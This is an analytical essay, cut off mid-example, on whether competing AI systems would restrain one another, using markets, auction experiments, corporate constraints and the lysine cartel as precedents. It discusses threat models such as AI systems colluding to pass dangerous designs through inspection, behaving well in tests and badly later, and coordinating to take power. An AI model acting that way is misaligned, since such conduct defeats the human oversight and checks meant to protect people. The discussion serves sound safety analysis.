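# Markets as distributed intelligence, and whether competing AI systems would keep one another in check

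## The argument that competing AI systems would keep one another in check

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group or institution to solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. Markets and large companies are the standard examples. No single engineer can design every part of a smartphone, yet companies do it every year. Some economists and technologists describe these institutions as superhuman intelligences that already exist. They argue that competition keeps markets and companies tolerable, and that a world with many competing AI systems should be tolerable too, because the others would restrain any system that turned against human interests. Several AI risk researchers reject this inference because they expect very capable AI systems to cooperate with one another and leave people out.

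An AI system is any AI in use, from a chatbot to a program that sets prices. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal. For example, an agent asked to fix a software bug will read files, run tests and edit code until the tests pass.

A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at most mental tasks, so no company qualifies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes superintelligence that comes from speed, from numbers and from quality of thought. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, applies his distinction to companies and finds that they come closest to superintelligence from numbers. A company can do enormous jobs if managers can split them into pieces that individual people can handle. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not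 have invented general relativity. Companies work at human speed and rely on human thinking, so experience with them supports only limited conclusions about AI.

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that conflict with what its developers, its users or the public want. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares this problem to one with contracts. No contract covers every circumstance, so someone hired under one always has some room to act against the employer's wishes. A developer who trains an AI system by rewarding good results has the same problem, because no reward captures everything the developer cares about. The system may become very good at pursuing a goal without its developer being sure what that goal is.

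### The steps and who has argued for them

The argument has five steps.

1. Markets and large companies outperform any individual at many tasks.
2. Neither has human welfare as its aim. Companies seek profit, and a market as a whole seeks nothing.
3. People can live with them all the same, because rivals, customers and the law restrain them.
4. Advanced AI will also consist of many systems, with different owners and comparable abilities.
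5. So if one AI system is misaligned, its rivals will restrain it.

Few supporters defend all five steps. The conclusion, step 5, depends on step 3, but in step 3 the restraint comes from rivals, customers and the law, while in step 5 it comes from rivals alone.

The idea of markets as distributed intelligence goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices put to use scattered knowledge that no planner could gather in one place. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, call markets the best existing example of a superintelligent system and turn Hayek's argument against the idea of a "singleton", a single AI or committee in control of the whole world. They argue that a singleton would need to watch every street and listen in every café to allocate resources well, and that people have long resisted such surveillance. They would prefer that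 each person had an AI system tuned to his or her own knowledge. They concede in a footnote, though, that one can take over the world without being able to run it well. This is a large concession, because Hayek's argument gives a reason to think that a single AI ruler would manage an economy badly, but not that anyone would stop it from taking power.

The physicist Garrett Lisi compared future machine-run companies to today's corporations in *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, a short 2015 essay for the website Edge. Corporations, he wrote, are autonomous non-human entities that pursue their missions without any care for human beings. They have done great damage, but they compete by supplying goods and mostly obey the law. Lisi expected boards of directors to delegate more and more decisions to computers, and he expected the resulting machine-run companies to behave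 much as companies do now. The first machines with superhuman intelligence would be expensive to run, he reasoned, so they would have to earn money by serving customers. He claimed only that their motive to serve people would last "at least for a while".

Lisi made an exception for governments, which he thought would probably operate the first superintelligent machines. A government writes its own laws, and it competes through taxation, force and war. If that is what makes a machine-run government dangerous, then machine-run companies are safe largely because they must obey laws they cannot rewrite. Competition alone would not make them safe, since governments compete too.

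The economist Robin Hanson gave the fullest version of this argument in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), a Quillette essay opposing a proposed six-month moratorium on AI research. Large organisations, which he calls "superintelligent" in quotation marks, supply most AI systems, and they monitor and test them closely because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage. Hanson expected many organisations to supply many systems, with the best in each area facing several rivals of similar ability. He also expected progress to be gradual even if rapid, so that no one invention would change everything at once. On these assumptions, the worst failures would resemble a manager stealing from a firm's owners, which harms the firm but seldom endangers anyone else. Where failures would harm outsiders more than the firm, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

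The argument depends heavily on the assumption that AI progress is gradual. AISafety.info's *Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways* points out that lawsuits and competing brands restrain only AI systems that stay within the legal order. If progress came in sudden large advances, a leading system might get far enough ahead to dismantle the courts, and customers could then no longer protect themselves by changing brands. The article adds that even smooth progress may not be enough, since AI systems could still at some point become able to coordinate and take power together.

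The engineer Eric Drexler has given the fullest defence of the step about many systems. *Reframing Superintelligence*, his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed thinking of advanced AI as a wide range of services that perform particular tasks, rather than as one mind with its own goals, as earlier work had imagined it. Drexler has also argued that developers can design systems that do not collude. Systems collude when they are supposed to compete with or check one another but instead cooperate at the expense of others. He insists that this argument does not depend on keeping the systems' intelligence low. He returned to the theme in January 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a post in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*.

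In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, published in WIRED in 2023, David Brin, a science-fiction writer trained in physics, argued that only one method has ever curbed powerful people: setting them against each other in arenas with rules, such as markets, courts, science and elections. He expected that soon only AI systems would be quick enough to catch other AI systems cheating, so he wanted humans to reward them for denouncing one another. Brin said this arrangement would have to be built. He wanted developers and institutions to make AI into separate individuals of roughly equal strength, each with a registered identity tied to a particular piece of hardware, and everyone to refuse business to a system that could not prove its identity. He did not claim to know that the scheme would work. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, the book *Gaming the Future* similarly predicts that a variety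 of AI systems will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the conclusion most bluntly in a January 2024 interview with TIME. If someone builds a bad AI, he said, "it's my good AI against your bad AI", and smarter good systems will take the bad ones down as police or armies would. The interviewer objected that police and armies hold a monopoly on force, which nobody would hold if anyone could download a powerful model. LeCun answered that many Americans already own very powerful weapons, but this does not really meet the objection. Police keep order because they are stronger than the people they arrest, so the comparison holds only if well-behaved systems stay permanently ahead. LeCun did say that he wanted "the good guys" to stay ahead by progressing faster. Brin's proposal sounds similar but relies on the competing systems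 being equal in power.

Critics of this argument include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent systems would cooperate with each other and not with humanity. Paul Christiano has described how AI systems could take power together even without a sudden leap in capability, and Andrew Critch holds that competition among AI systems could itself cause harm.

### Competition between companies and competition between AI systems

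Supporters of the argument often don't distinguish between two kinds of competition. The companies that build AI compete for customers, while the AI systems might compete for resources or rewards, or because their developers have set one to inspect another. Hanson writes mainly about companies and Brin about AI systems. LeCun discusses both in a single answer, first saying that open development keeps the good side ahead and then that good systems defeat bad ones.

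Competition disciplines companies through lost sales and lawsuits. AISafety.info gives the example of a household robot that should put a knife in the dishwasher and instead stabs its owner. The owner sues and buys another brand, and over time manufacturers learn to build robots that do not do this. Robots do not need to watch one another for this to work. But the pressure falls on the manufacturer, and it changes the robot's behavior only if the manufacturer can find and correct the fault. With a misaligned system, the manufacturer may be unable to do either. A system that behaves well in tests and badly later, or that its developer can no longer correct, can ruin the developer and still behave the same way. Hanson would reply that companies test for deception, much as people do with each other, and monitor more closely when circumstances change. That seems a reasonable answer for systems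 that a company can still understand and switch off.

AI systems can compete without a market. One developer can train two models and reward the second for every flaw it finds in the first. Companies can also compete fiercely while their AI systems do not compete. If two banks compete for the same depositors but both run their accounts on copies of one model, both copies will share any bad aim the model has. Evidence that AI companies compete hard is easy to find, but it does little to show whether any AI system is ready to expose another.

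### Five questions about any system of rivals

A check is anything that detects harmful conduct by a system and stops it or makes it unprofitable. Evidence on whether rivals act as checks comes from markets, companies, designs for safer AI and experiments with AI agents, and it bears on five questions.

1. *Is there a rival of comparable power?* *The Polarity Problem* contrasts unipolar outcomes, in which a single superintelligence shapes the future, with multipolar ones, in which several do. A system that gains enough power to control much of the future has a reason to prevent any other from catching up. Many systems of equal strength today are therefore no guarantee of many tomorrow, and a rival that exists but is much weaker may be no check at all.

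2. *Does the rival gain by resisting or exposing misconduct?* A rival can also gain by keeping quiet, by copying the misconduct or by asking for a share of the proceeds. Brin would tilt the balance with rewards such as extra memory or processing power for a system that reports wrongdoing. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes the same idea, in which people place misaligned systems in situations where each does best by betraying the others, and then argues that they would side with one another anyway.

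3. *Can rivals reach and keep an agreement at others' expense?* In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky imagines one system that designs advanced machinery and another that inspects the designs for danger. The two want different things, but the designer can offer the inspector half of everything it gains if a dangerous design goes through. If each can verify that the other will keep its word, perhaps by examining its code, the inspection is worthless. Hanson doubts that such coalitions form easily. He notes that a first violent seizure of property is hard to coordinate and that those who start one must fear becoming the targets of the next.

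4. *Do they fail independently?* Suppose one system misses a tenth of harmful acts and a second system, checking the same acts, also misses a tenth. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one harmful act in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same acts, one in ten still gets through and the second system has added nothing. Correlated errors, meaning mistakes that different systems make on the same cases more often than chance would produce, can therefore defeat a check without any collusion or ill will.

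5. *Who enforces the rules, and are outsiders protected?* Rivals can restrain each other and still harm everyone else. Hanson grants that competing firms sometimes pollute or cheat customers in ways the customers cannot see, though he thinks such cases are rare. The programmer Kevin Lacker, whose version of the argument Matuschak (2023), in *Can humanity live with a misaligned ASI?*, summarises, would have people add a few rules for the competing systems, such as a ban on violence. Matuschak doubts that anyone could define such rules well, and he sees no particular reason why a balance of power among AI systems should benefit humans or keep them alive. Salib and Goldstein (2026), writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, would bring AI systems inside the law by giving them some of the private rights that companies have, including the right to make contracts and hold property. Under present law,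 they argue, humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other whatever the other does, even though the conflict would cost both dearly. Courts restrain companies partly because companies own things that a judgment can take away. An AI system that owns nothing has no such stake, and a court can reach only the people or companies behind it.

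## How the price system uses knowledge that no one holds in full

The price system is the set of market prices through which buyers and sellers adjust to one another without a central plan. It is the oldest of the supposed superhuman intelligences, and the usual account of how it works comes from a single article, Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek thought the difficult problem was how to use facts that exist only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the heads of many separate people. He objected that economists of his day skipped this problem by assuming that somebody already has all the facts about resources, techniques and wants, which leaves only a calculation.

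### What a user of tin needs to know

Hayek was writing about ordinary knowledge of local circumstances. A shipper makes a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house has just come free. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly, and scientific training doesn't supply it. Hayek argued that a central planner could not collect it, for two reasons. Planners work from statistics, which have to lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, though these details may determine what someone on the spot should do. The facts also keep changing, so the planner would have to revise the plan every day. He concluded that the people who know the local facts must make the decisions.

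Those people know little about the rest of the economy, so they rely on prices. In Hayek's example, somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of tin disappears. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A manufacturer who uses tin doesn't need to know which of the two happened, or where, because the higher price is enough reason to use less. Some manufacturers switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive, so the people who use those substitutes cut back too. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, although perhaps only a handful know why. Hayek called this a "marvel", but he did not think it was perfect, and he thought it worked less well where prices are rigid.

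He also granted that a single mind with all the information might conceivably reach the same result, but he argued that no single mind could ever have it.

### An auction with eight traders

A small auction is a numerical example of this. Four buyers each want one unit of a good, and four sellers can each supply one. The buyers value it at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and the sellers' costs are 3, 5, 7 and 9. At any price between 6 and 7, exactly two buyers and two sellers want to trade. At 6.50, these four traders gain the following amounts.

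| Buyer's value | Buyer's gain | Seller's cost | Seller's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.50 | 3 | 3.50 |
| 8 | 1.50 | 5 | 1.50 |
| 6 | no trade | 7 | no trade |
| 4 | no trade | 9 | no trade |

The gains add up to 10, because the buyers get goods worth 18 to them and the sellers spend 8 supplying them. The price only determines how buyers and sellers split that gain. No other set of trades yields a larger total, and some yield less. If the buyer at 10 traded with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on down, all eight people could trade, but each pair would gain 1 and the total would be 4.

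Each trader knows one of the eight numbers, and nobody needs to know them all. A seller who can supply the good for 3 but holds out for 9 loses the sale to someone who asks for less, so the rivals restrain one another in this limited respect.

If the seller with the lowest cost leaves the market, as when a mine closes, the price has to rise to between 7 and 8 before the numbers of willing buyers and sellers match again. At that price, the seller whose cost is 7 starts to sell. If no seller leaves but a fifth buyer arrives who values the good at 12, this has the same effect. If both things happen at once, the price rises above 8, and the buyer who values the good at 8 stops buying without having learned about either event.

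A total gain of 10 can go mostly to one side. If the four sellers formed a cartel and all asked for 8, the same two trades could still take place and the total would still be 10, but the buyers' share would fall from 5 to 2.

### Experiments with human and random traders

Hayek gave no evidence that real traders find the right price. The economist Vernon Smith looked for some in classrooms, and in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962) he reported ten experiments from a six-year period, most of them with students. Each buyer received a card with the highest price they could pay, and each seller a card with the lowest price they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. For five to ten minutes, anyone could call out a bid or an offer, and anyone could accept one. Economists call this a double auction because both sides quote prices. Smith then reopened the market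 with the same cards so that the traders could learn from the earlier prices.

Smith knew all the cards, so he could work out the price at which as many buyers as sellers would want to trade. In the first test, with cards from $0.75 to $3.25, this predicted price was $2.00. The average price was $1.80 in the first period and $2.03 in the fifth. Over the same periods, the standard deviation of prices around the predicted price fell from 11.8 percent of that price to 3.5 percent. In eight of the ten tests, prices moved strongly towards the prediction.

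In one of the two exceptions, every seller's card carried the same minimum, $3.10, so a sale at the predicted price brought no profit. Prices settled about 20 cents higher, and Smith wrote that the sellers presented a solid front. When he later ran the same design with real money and paid traders five cents per trade, every trade was at $3.10 by the third period. In the other exception, only sellers could quote prices, as in an ordinary shop. Several buyers overpaid at the start and then refused high offers, and prices stayed below the prediction. Smith had run only one such test and wanted more before drawing conclusions.

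Smith's main result was that prices tend towards the predicted level if one can prohibit collusion and keep all bids, offers and trades public, and in his classroom he could do both. The economist Edward Chamberlin had earlier let students walk around and bargain in pairs. Their prices were volatile, and they obtained only a fraction of the possible gains. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* later looked for conditions under which Smith's result fails. Prices still reached the predicted level when traders knew everybody's values and costs, but they consistently failed to reach it when some traders had market power, meaning that they could move the price by holding back. Competition of this kind therefore seems to need rivals of comparable power to work as a check.

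Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, went further by removing the human traders. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, describes the study's origin. After the stock market crash of 1987, he taught a course on trading programs at Carnegie Mellon University. Twelve students, six buying and six selling, first traded by hand in a market where theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and their prices quickly settled in the low eighties. The students then wrote programs to trade for them, and prices again reached the predicted range, though with more volatility. They wanted Sunder to enter a program as well.

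Shyam Sunder and Dan Gode wrote a one-line trading program. A seller asked for a random amount between its cost and $200, and a buyer offered a random amount between zero and its value. The program had no memory, and its only restriction was that it never proposed a price at which it would lose money. Twelve copies of it traded with one another. Prices jumped around more than they had when students traded, but they ended up near the predicted range. Efficiency, the share of the greatest possible total gain that traders actually obtain, was about 99 percent, practically the same as for the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this and did not find one.

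The auction with eight traders suggests why this happens. Suppose all eight choose at random in this way, with a ceiling of 20. On any one try, the bid of the buyer who values the good at 10 has about a 14 in 100 chance of meeting the offer of the seller whose cost is 3. For the buyer who values it at 4, the chance is less than 1 in 100. The people who ought to trade therefore usually find each other first, though none of them is trying to.

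Much of the rest of a market's efficiency comes from its rules. Sunder considers a good that one buyer wants badly and many others hardly want. If chance alone decides who gets it, almost all of the possible gain may be lost. If traders must honor their bids and the highest bid goes first, the expected efficiency of random traders rises to 75 percent in the worst case. Letting sellers as well as buyers quote prices raises it to 81 percent.

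The economists Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute the interpretation of these results. They simulated 150 trading periods with the random program and found a median standard deviation of prices of 8.53, compared with 1.70 for people who had already traded for several periods. They argue that prices this scattered have not converged, and compare them to a grain exchange where one wheat contract sells for $624 and the next, ten minutes later, for $371. They also deny that the no-loss restriction is a market rule. An auctioneer can stop people from bidding money they do not have, but cannot know what the good is worth to them and so cannot stop them from overpaying. In their view, the restriction was good sense that Gode and Sunder had built into the traders, and random traders without it did not trade efficiently.

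It is hard to disagree with the critics about the restriction, but they accept that the restricted traders reached efficient outcomes, and a trader needs very little sense to refuse to lose money. A replication, *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, found that the high efficiency also depended on another rule. In the original program, every completed trade cancelled all outstanding bids and offers, which forced everyone to draw new random numbers.

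So most of what a double auction achieves requires neither clever traders nor a clever overseer. Good rules can apparently make up for poor traders, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to design a market for AI agents, as researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed. But this is not evidence about very capable traders, because programs that pick random numbers cannot form a cartel.

### Whether a market is an intelligence in the sense the argument needs

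Sunder concludes that the rules of markets seem to contain a certain kind of intelligence. Markets certainly have collective intelligence, since even the eight traders find the best set of trades, which none of them could have worked out alone. But the argument about competing AI systems also uses markets as a precedent for living with misaligned AI, and a market has no aims that could conflict with anyone's.

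A market can be described as minimizing something without having efficiency as an aim. Smith's article illustrates this with the total that all traders would gain at a given price if everyone who wanted to trade at that price could do so. In the auction with eight traders, this total is 10 at a price of 6.50, 11 at 8 and 13 at 9. It is smallest where the auction tends to settle, and Smith showed that this holds for competitive markets in general. Smith compared this to electric circuits, in which current flows so as to minimize heat loss. A circuit does this without looking for ways to save heat against its owner's wishes.

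A market has no plan or model of the world, though its traders have plans. If a parliament decides to tax tin or ban its sale, the market will not notice the debate, hide its intentions or try to stop the vote. Tin companies may do all of these things, which is one reason to consider companies separately. A misaligned AI system is worrying mainly because it might do them too, whereas no price system has done so in centuries of experience.

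A market can do harm even though it has no aims. Suppose that each unit sold in the small auction causes 6 worth of damage to a neighbor who is not part of it. The two trades now produce a gain of 10 and damage of 12, but the price is still between 6 and 7 because the neighbor makes no bids. Competition among the sellers doesn't protect the neighbor, and if anything it makes matters worse, since a seller who paid for the damage would lose business to one who did not. A tax of 6 per unit would leave only the one trade whose gain exceeds its damage, but somebody outside the market has to impose it.

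The market also needs outsiders to enforce ordinary trades. Smith's traders kept their word because he treated each accepted bid as a binding contract, and Sunder attributes much of the efficiency in his simulations to the same rule. Outside the classroom, people rely on property law and courts for this. A seller who could take the money and keep the goods would have little reason to compete on price. Anyone who expects AI systems to restrain one another as sellers do must therefore say who will enforce their agreements.

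In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues put large AI models in the same class as markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy. They argue that all of these turn something too complicated for anyone to grasp into a summary that people can use. A price summarizes a vast number of facts about production and wants, a government statistic summarizes a population, and a large model summarizes a huge body of text and images. Each summary loses information. Market prices may leave out carbon emissions, and central banks that watched a few key variables paid little attention to the housing market before the 2008 crisis.

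On this view, it is a mistake to see a large model as an agent in the making, just as it has long been a mistake to talk about markets and states as if they were persons. In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi, two members of the group, add that markets, bureaucracies and existing AI all lack anything one could reasonably call intentions. They do not find this reassuring, because such systems can look monstrous to the people they harm.

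If Farrell and colleagues are right that large models are not agents, markets are a good guide to AI, but their history suggests relying on regulators more than on rivals. They note that people inside and outside the markets had to work for a long time to get deposit insurance and the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. If AI systems become agents with goals of their own, which the article allows might happen later, markets are a poor guide. The claim that large models are not agents seems more plausible for a model that answers a question than for one that chooses its own steps on a long task, and the argument about rivals is mostly about the second kind. Neither case gives much support to the idea that competition alone would be enough to keep AI systems in check.

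### Whether AI could replace market coordination

Hayek's argument has long been a standard objection to central planning, and some economists now ask whether AI will undermine it. In a 2023 Project Syndicate column, *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu suggested that even if Hayek was right to favor decentralization, AI may have fundamentally changed the situation.

Marian Tupy and the economist Peter Boettke took the opposite view in the Wall Street Journal in 2025, and the economist Alex Tabarrok quotes them at length in the Marginal Revolution post *AIs and Spontaneous Order*. Their main point is that people create prices by bidding against one another for scarce things, and entrepreneurs keep changing them by testing ideas about what customers will want, so prices do not already exist for a computer to collect. They credit the underlying argument to the economist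 Ludwig von Mises, who argued in 1920 that without real exchange, planners have no meaningful prices for things like steel and so cannot tell whether sending it to railways instead of hospitals adds value or destroys it.

In the auction with eight traders, a planner who knew all eight numbers could pick the two best trades in a moment, without prices or AI. The difficulty in so small a case is getting the numbers, because buyers who expect to pay what they say the good is worth to them will say less. Sunder cites a proof by the economist Leonid Hurwicz that traders have this kind of incentive to hide the truth. An AI system might get around the problem by guessing people's values from their past behavior, which would work best for things they have bought many times before. Tupy and Boettke's argument is strongest for a product that nobody has yet tried to sell, where such guesses would help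 much less and the buyers themselves may not know what they would pay.

Tabarrok adds that no single AI will plan everything. He says millions of AI agents will buy and sell, each will have to account for the others' decisions, and the economy will become harder to predict as fast as computers improve. This depends on his claim that no AI will get far ahead of the rest. The fourth step of the argument about rivals, that there will be many systems of comparable ability, is the same claim, so his reply to the planners is not independent evidence for it.

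Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask a more modest question about who should make decisions inside firms and across the economy. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, describes their model as having a headquarters and local "entrepreneurs". An organization works best if knowledge and decisions are in the same place. Hayek's solution was to leave decisions to whoever has the knowledge, but AI may make it easier to move the knowledge to headquarters. Suppose the manager of a supermarket branch knows that a yearly festival empties the bread shelves. While only she knows this, the chain has to let her do the ordering. If an AI system can learn the same thing from sales records, headquarters can order for every branch.

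Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe two ways AI can favor centralization. It can write down local knowledge that existed only in people's heads, and it can process far more information than any head office could before. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find the early evidence largely consistent with this. But firms grow and industries concentrate for many other reasons, so the evidence does not yet show much about AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss conditions that would still favor decentralization.

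Tupy and Boettke could be right about planners while Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right about firms, since a large firm can still buy its steel at a market price. If both pairs are right, Drago and Laine's case against a single AI ruler would be weaker, because it relied on local knowledge being hard to gather. Prices can also survive while the number of independent sellers shrinks. Hayek described monopoly as a halfway house between central planning and competition.

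## How far rivals and the law restrain companies

Companies, unlike markets, have aims and make plans, so they more closely resemble a misaligned AI system. Lisi and Hanson both based their arguments on companies. The comparison is reassuring only to the extent that what has kept companies in check would also work on an AI system.

### What a company can do that a person cannot

Of Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence, companies come closest to the one that comes from many minds working together. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article from Arbital, a website that dealt largely with the safety of advanced AI, gives the example of aircraft design. Boeing can probably design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone, because one team can work on the wings while another works on the landing gear.

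Suppose a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at Go in 2010, before programs could beat the best professionals. It could have picked the strongest player on its staff, but it would then have played only about as well as that one person and lost to the world champion. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game over the internet against a team that anyone could join and that chose its moves by vote.

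A company can also ask many people for ideas and pick the best one, but the benefit of asking more people shrinks quickly. If the quality of ideas averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15, the best of ten ideas will average about 123, the best of a hundred about 138 and the best of a thousand about 149. Real companies do worse, because colleagues tend to think alike and a manager still has to recognize the best idea.

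According to Arbital, business strategy is more like Go than aircraft design. Companies usually plan worse than their smartest employee, and their share prices often fall after they do something stupid, which suggests that outsiders could see the mistake. This matters for the comparison with AI because escaping control is largely a matter of strategy. A company may have more money and lawyers than the regulators pursuing it, but it doesn't come up with plans that no human could have thought of.

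A reader of the AISafety.info article on companies disputed this limit. The reader saw no reason why many minds, if organized cleverly enough rather than merely working side by side, could not think more deeply or even faster than any one of them. This is hard to rule out in principle, but large companies have had strong reasons to look for such a method, and they still pay a great deal for exceptional individuals, which suggests they have not found one.

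### What holds a company back

Rivals are only one restraint on a company. Customers can leave or sue, and governments can change the law. Arbital also lists alliances of other companies, trading partners and a public with its own opinions. All of these groups consist of people who think as fast as those inside the company and are at least as clever.

Much of the pressure falls on managers personally. A chief executive can go to prison or lose their reputation even if the company profits from a crime, so executives sometimes give up company profit to stay out of trouble. Arbital gives the example of a company that has a rival's chief executive murdered. The company might gain, but the employees who arranged the murder would bear the greatest legal risk and receive only part of the benefit.

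Employees can also refuse to carry out a company's plan, or report it. Arbital points out that even tobacco companies, which have done a great deal of harm, consist entirely of people, who would object to a plan that killed them along with everyone else. A company therefore seldom acts against the personal interests of all its directors, staff and shareholders at once. Nobody had to design this safeguard, because every company so far has had human members.

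### What an AI system would lack

Arbital contrasts companies with a "paperclip maximizer", an imagined superintelligence that wants to turn everything into paperclips. The most important differences are that the superintelligence would be faster, could copy and improve itself, and would have no human members. There is a reasonable reply to each of these points, though some replies are much better than others.

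A company takes weeks or months to carry out a plan, which gives courts and competitors time to respond, but an AI system might act before any human noticed. The best reply to this concern is that other AI systems could watch it at the same speed, and that much of what it might want to do, such as building a factory, takes time however fast it thinks. This is fairly convincing for plans that need new buildings or machines, but less so for breaking into computers, where a whole attack can consist of software. It also assumes that the monitoring systems are reliable.

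A company grows by hiring people, who then have to explain things to one another. An AI system could run more copies of itself as soon as more computers became available, and according to Arbital, those copies would cooperate perfectly. However, the computers' owner can cut off the supply. Perfect cooperation is also an assumption, because a developer can set copies to work against each other. But the copies would probably still share the same aims, whereas a company's employees grew up in different families and want different things.

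Self-improvement could make a small lead decisive. No company can redesign its employees' brains, but an AI system might improve its own algorithms. If it also thought very fast, Arbital argues, a rival project two months behind might never catch up. Hanson replies that progress will be gradual, and rivals would presumably use AI to speed up their research too. Recent evidence lies between the two positions. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) examined internal data at the AI developer Anthropic in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. That is far from an explosion, but at twice the pace, a two-month lead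 represents as much progress as a four-month lead did before.

The hardest difference between companies and AI systems to answer is that AI systems have no human members. People still own the computers and approve the budgets, and developers train AI systems to refuse harmful requests, so a system could in principle act like an employee who objects. But the argument about rivals concerns systems whose training has gone wrong, which are the least likely to object. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property would give the systems something to lose, as managers have, but not a reason to want people to stay alive.

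Arbital's list describes an extreme case, and no existing AI system comes close to it. The differences also come in degrees, so the history of companies is still a fair guide to a system that works at roughly human speed and is overseen by people who understand what it is doing. That history becomes a worse guide as the system gets faster and more independent. A system powerful enough to achieve its goals by force would not need to bargain with rivals.

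### The lysine cartel

Even ordinary companies can escape the restraint of rivals by agreeing with them not to compete. A cartel is a group of competitors who do this to share the profit a monopolist would earn. The lysine cartel of the 1990s is one of the best documented because the FBI filmed its meetings.

Lysine is an amino acid that farmers add to animal feed, and worldwide sales were more than $600 million a year. Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American agricultural company, dominated the market along with four Asian-owned competitors, Ajinomoto, Biokyowa, Sewon and Cheil Jedang (NPR Illinois, 2001). In *Caught in the Act*, a speech for the US Justice Department, the official Hammond (2005) played extracts from the tapes to competition authorities in Paris and described how the five companies worked together.

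The executives needed an excuse to meet, so they set up an amino acid committee within a legitimate European trade association. They sent the association false agendas and discussed only the item listed as "Miscellaneous". At a meeting in Atlanta in January 1995, they arrived at different times so that customers in town for a poultry convention wouldn't notice them. They joked that the empty chairs were for the FBI and two of their large customers, Tyson Foods and ConAgra. ADM's president told an executive from his largest competitor about a company slogan, "Our competitors are our friends. Our customers are the enemy."

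At a meeting in Hawaii in March 1994, the executives agreed on a price of $1.16 for truckloads in the United States and Canada. It took effect the next day. They then set prices for other countries.

A price agreement on its own is fragile, because each member can sell more by secretly charging a little less. The cartel therefore also fixed quantities. The members added up what each had sold in the past year, estimated how much the market would grow and divided the growth among themselves. At a meeting in California in October 1993, they expected growth of 14,000 tons.

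Each company then reported its sales every month to a member that acted as auditor. The auditor sent everybody a score sheet comparing sales with quotas, so that a company above its quota could cut back. At the end of the year, any company that had sold more than its quota had to buy the excess amount from those that had sold too little, so it gained little by undercutting the others. The system relied on members to report their sales honestly. In Atlanta, they found that sales for the year had been on target.

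These companies were rivals of comparable power and were well placed to detect misconduct, but exposing it would have cost them money. Customers could not punish them by leaving, because all the large producers charged the agreed prices.

Mark Whitacre, who ran ADM's bioproducts division, exposed the price-fixing. He told the FBI about it after his wife threatened to do so herself, then recorded his colleagues and competitors for the agency. Agents hid a camera in a hotel lamp, and when Whitacre left a briefcase with a hidden recorder in a restaurant, an agent dressed as a hotel employee returned it to him during a meeting.

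The investigation became public in 1995. According to an article on the website of the campaign group CBG Network, ADM still seemed likely to escape until August 1996, when three Asian executives came to the Justice Department with notes of the meetings and confessed. The companies then pleaded guilty in quick succession. Hammond confirms that two Japanese executives and a Korean one agreed to cooperate after the searches, though he doesn't say the case was in trouble.

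ADM pleaded guilty in October 1996 and paid $100 million, which the Los Angeles Times' *ADM to Pay $100 Million to Settle Price-Fixing Case* (1996) called the largest criminal antitrust fine in history. Of that, $70 million was for lysine and $30 million was for citric acid, where ADM had taken part in another cartel (CNNfn, *ADM to plead guilty*, 1996). In 1998 a jury convicted three ADM executives, including Whitacre, and they went to prison. Whitacre had embezzled more than $10 million from ADM, some of it while working for the FBI, and so lost the government's promise not to prosecute him.

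The economist Connor (1998) estimated that the lysine and citric acid cartels overcharged American buyers by at least $250 million in 1994 and 1995. Penalties, damages and legal costs came to more than $740 million, about three times as much. If the overcharge is a rough measure of what the companies gained, a cartel facing costs on that scale could still expect to profit if its members thought the chance of getting caught was less than about one in three. Hammond says that international cartels such as the one in vitamins can run undetected for a decade or more, which helps explain why companies took the risk. The calculation is different for managers, who can go to prison.

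### Why leniency for the first to confess breaks cartels

Prosecutors can't rely on finding somebody like Whitacre. So since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised not to bring criminal charges against the first company that reports a cartel before an investigation has begun, if it meets certain conditions. Companies that confess later can usually hope only for a smaller fine. The European Union and many countries have similar programs.

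An example shows why it matters to be the first to confess. Suppose each member of a cartel expects to earn another $5 million if the cartel continues, and faces a $30 million fine if prosecutors prove the case. Each thinks prosecutors have a one in ten chance of doing so if nobody confesses. The expected fine is then $3 million, so silence is worth $2 million. Without leniency, a member that confesses is sure to pay $30 million, so nobody confesses.

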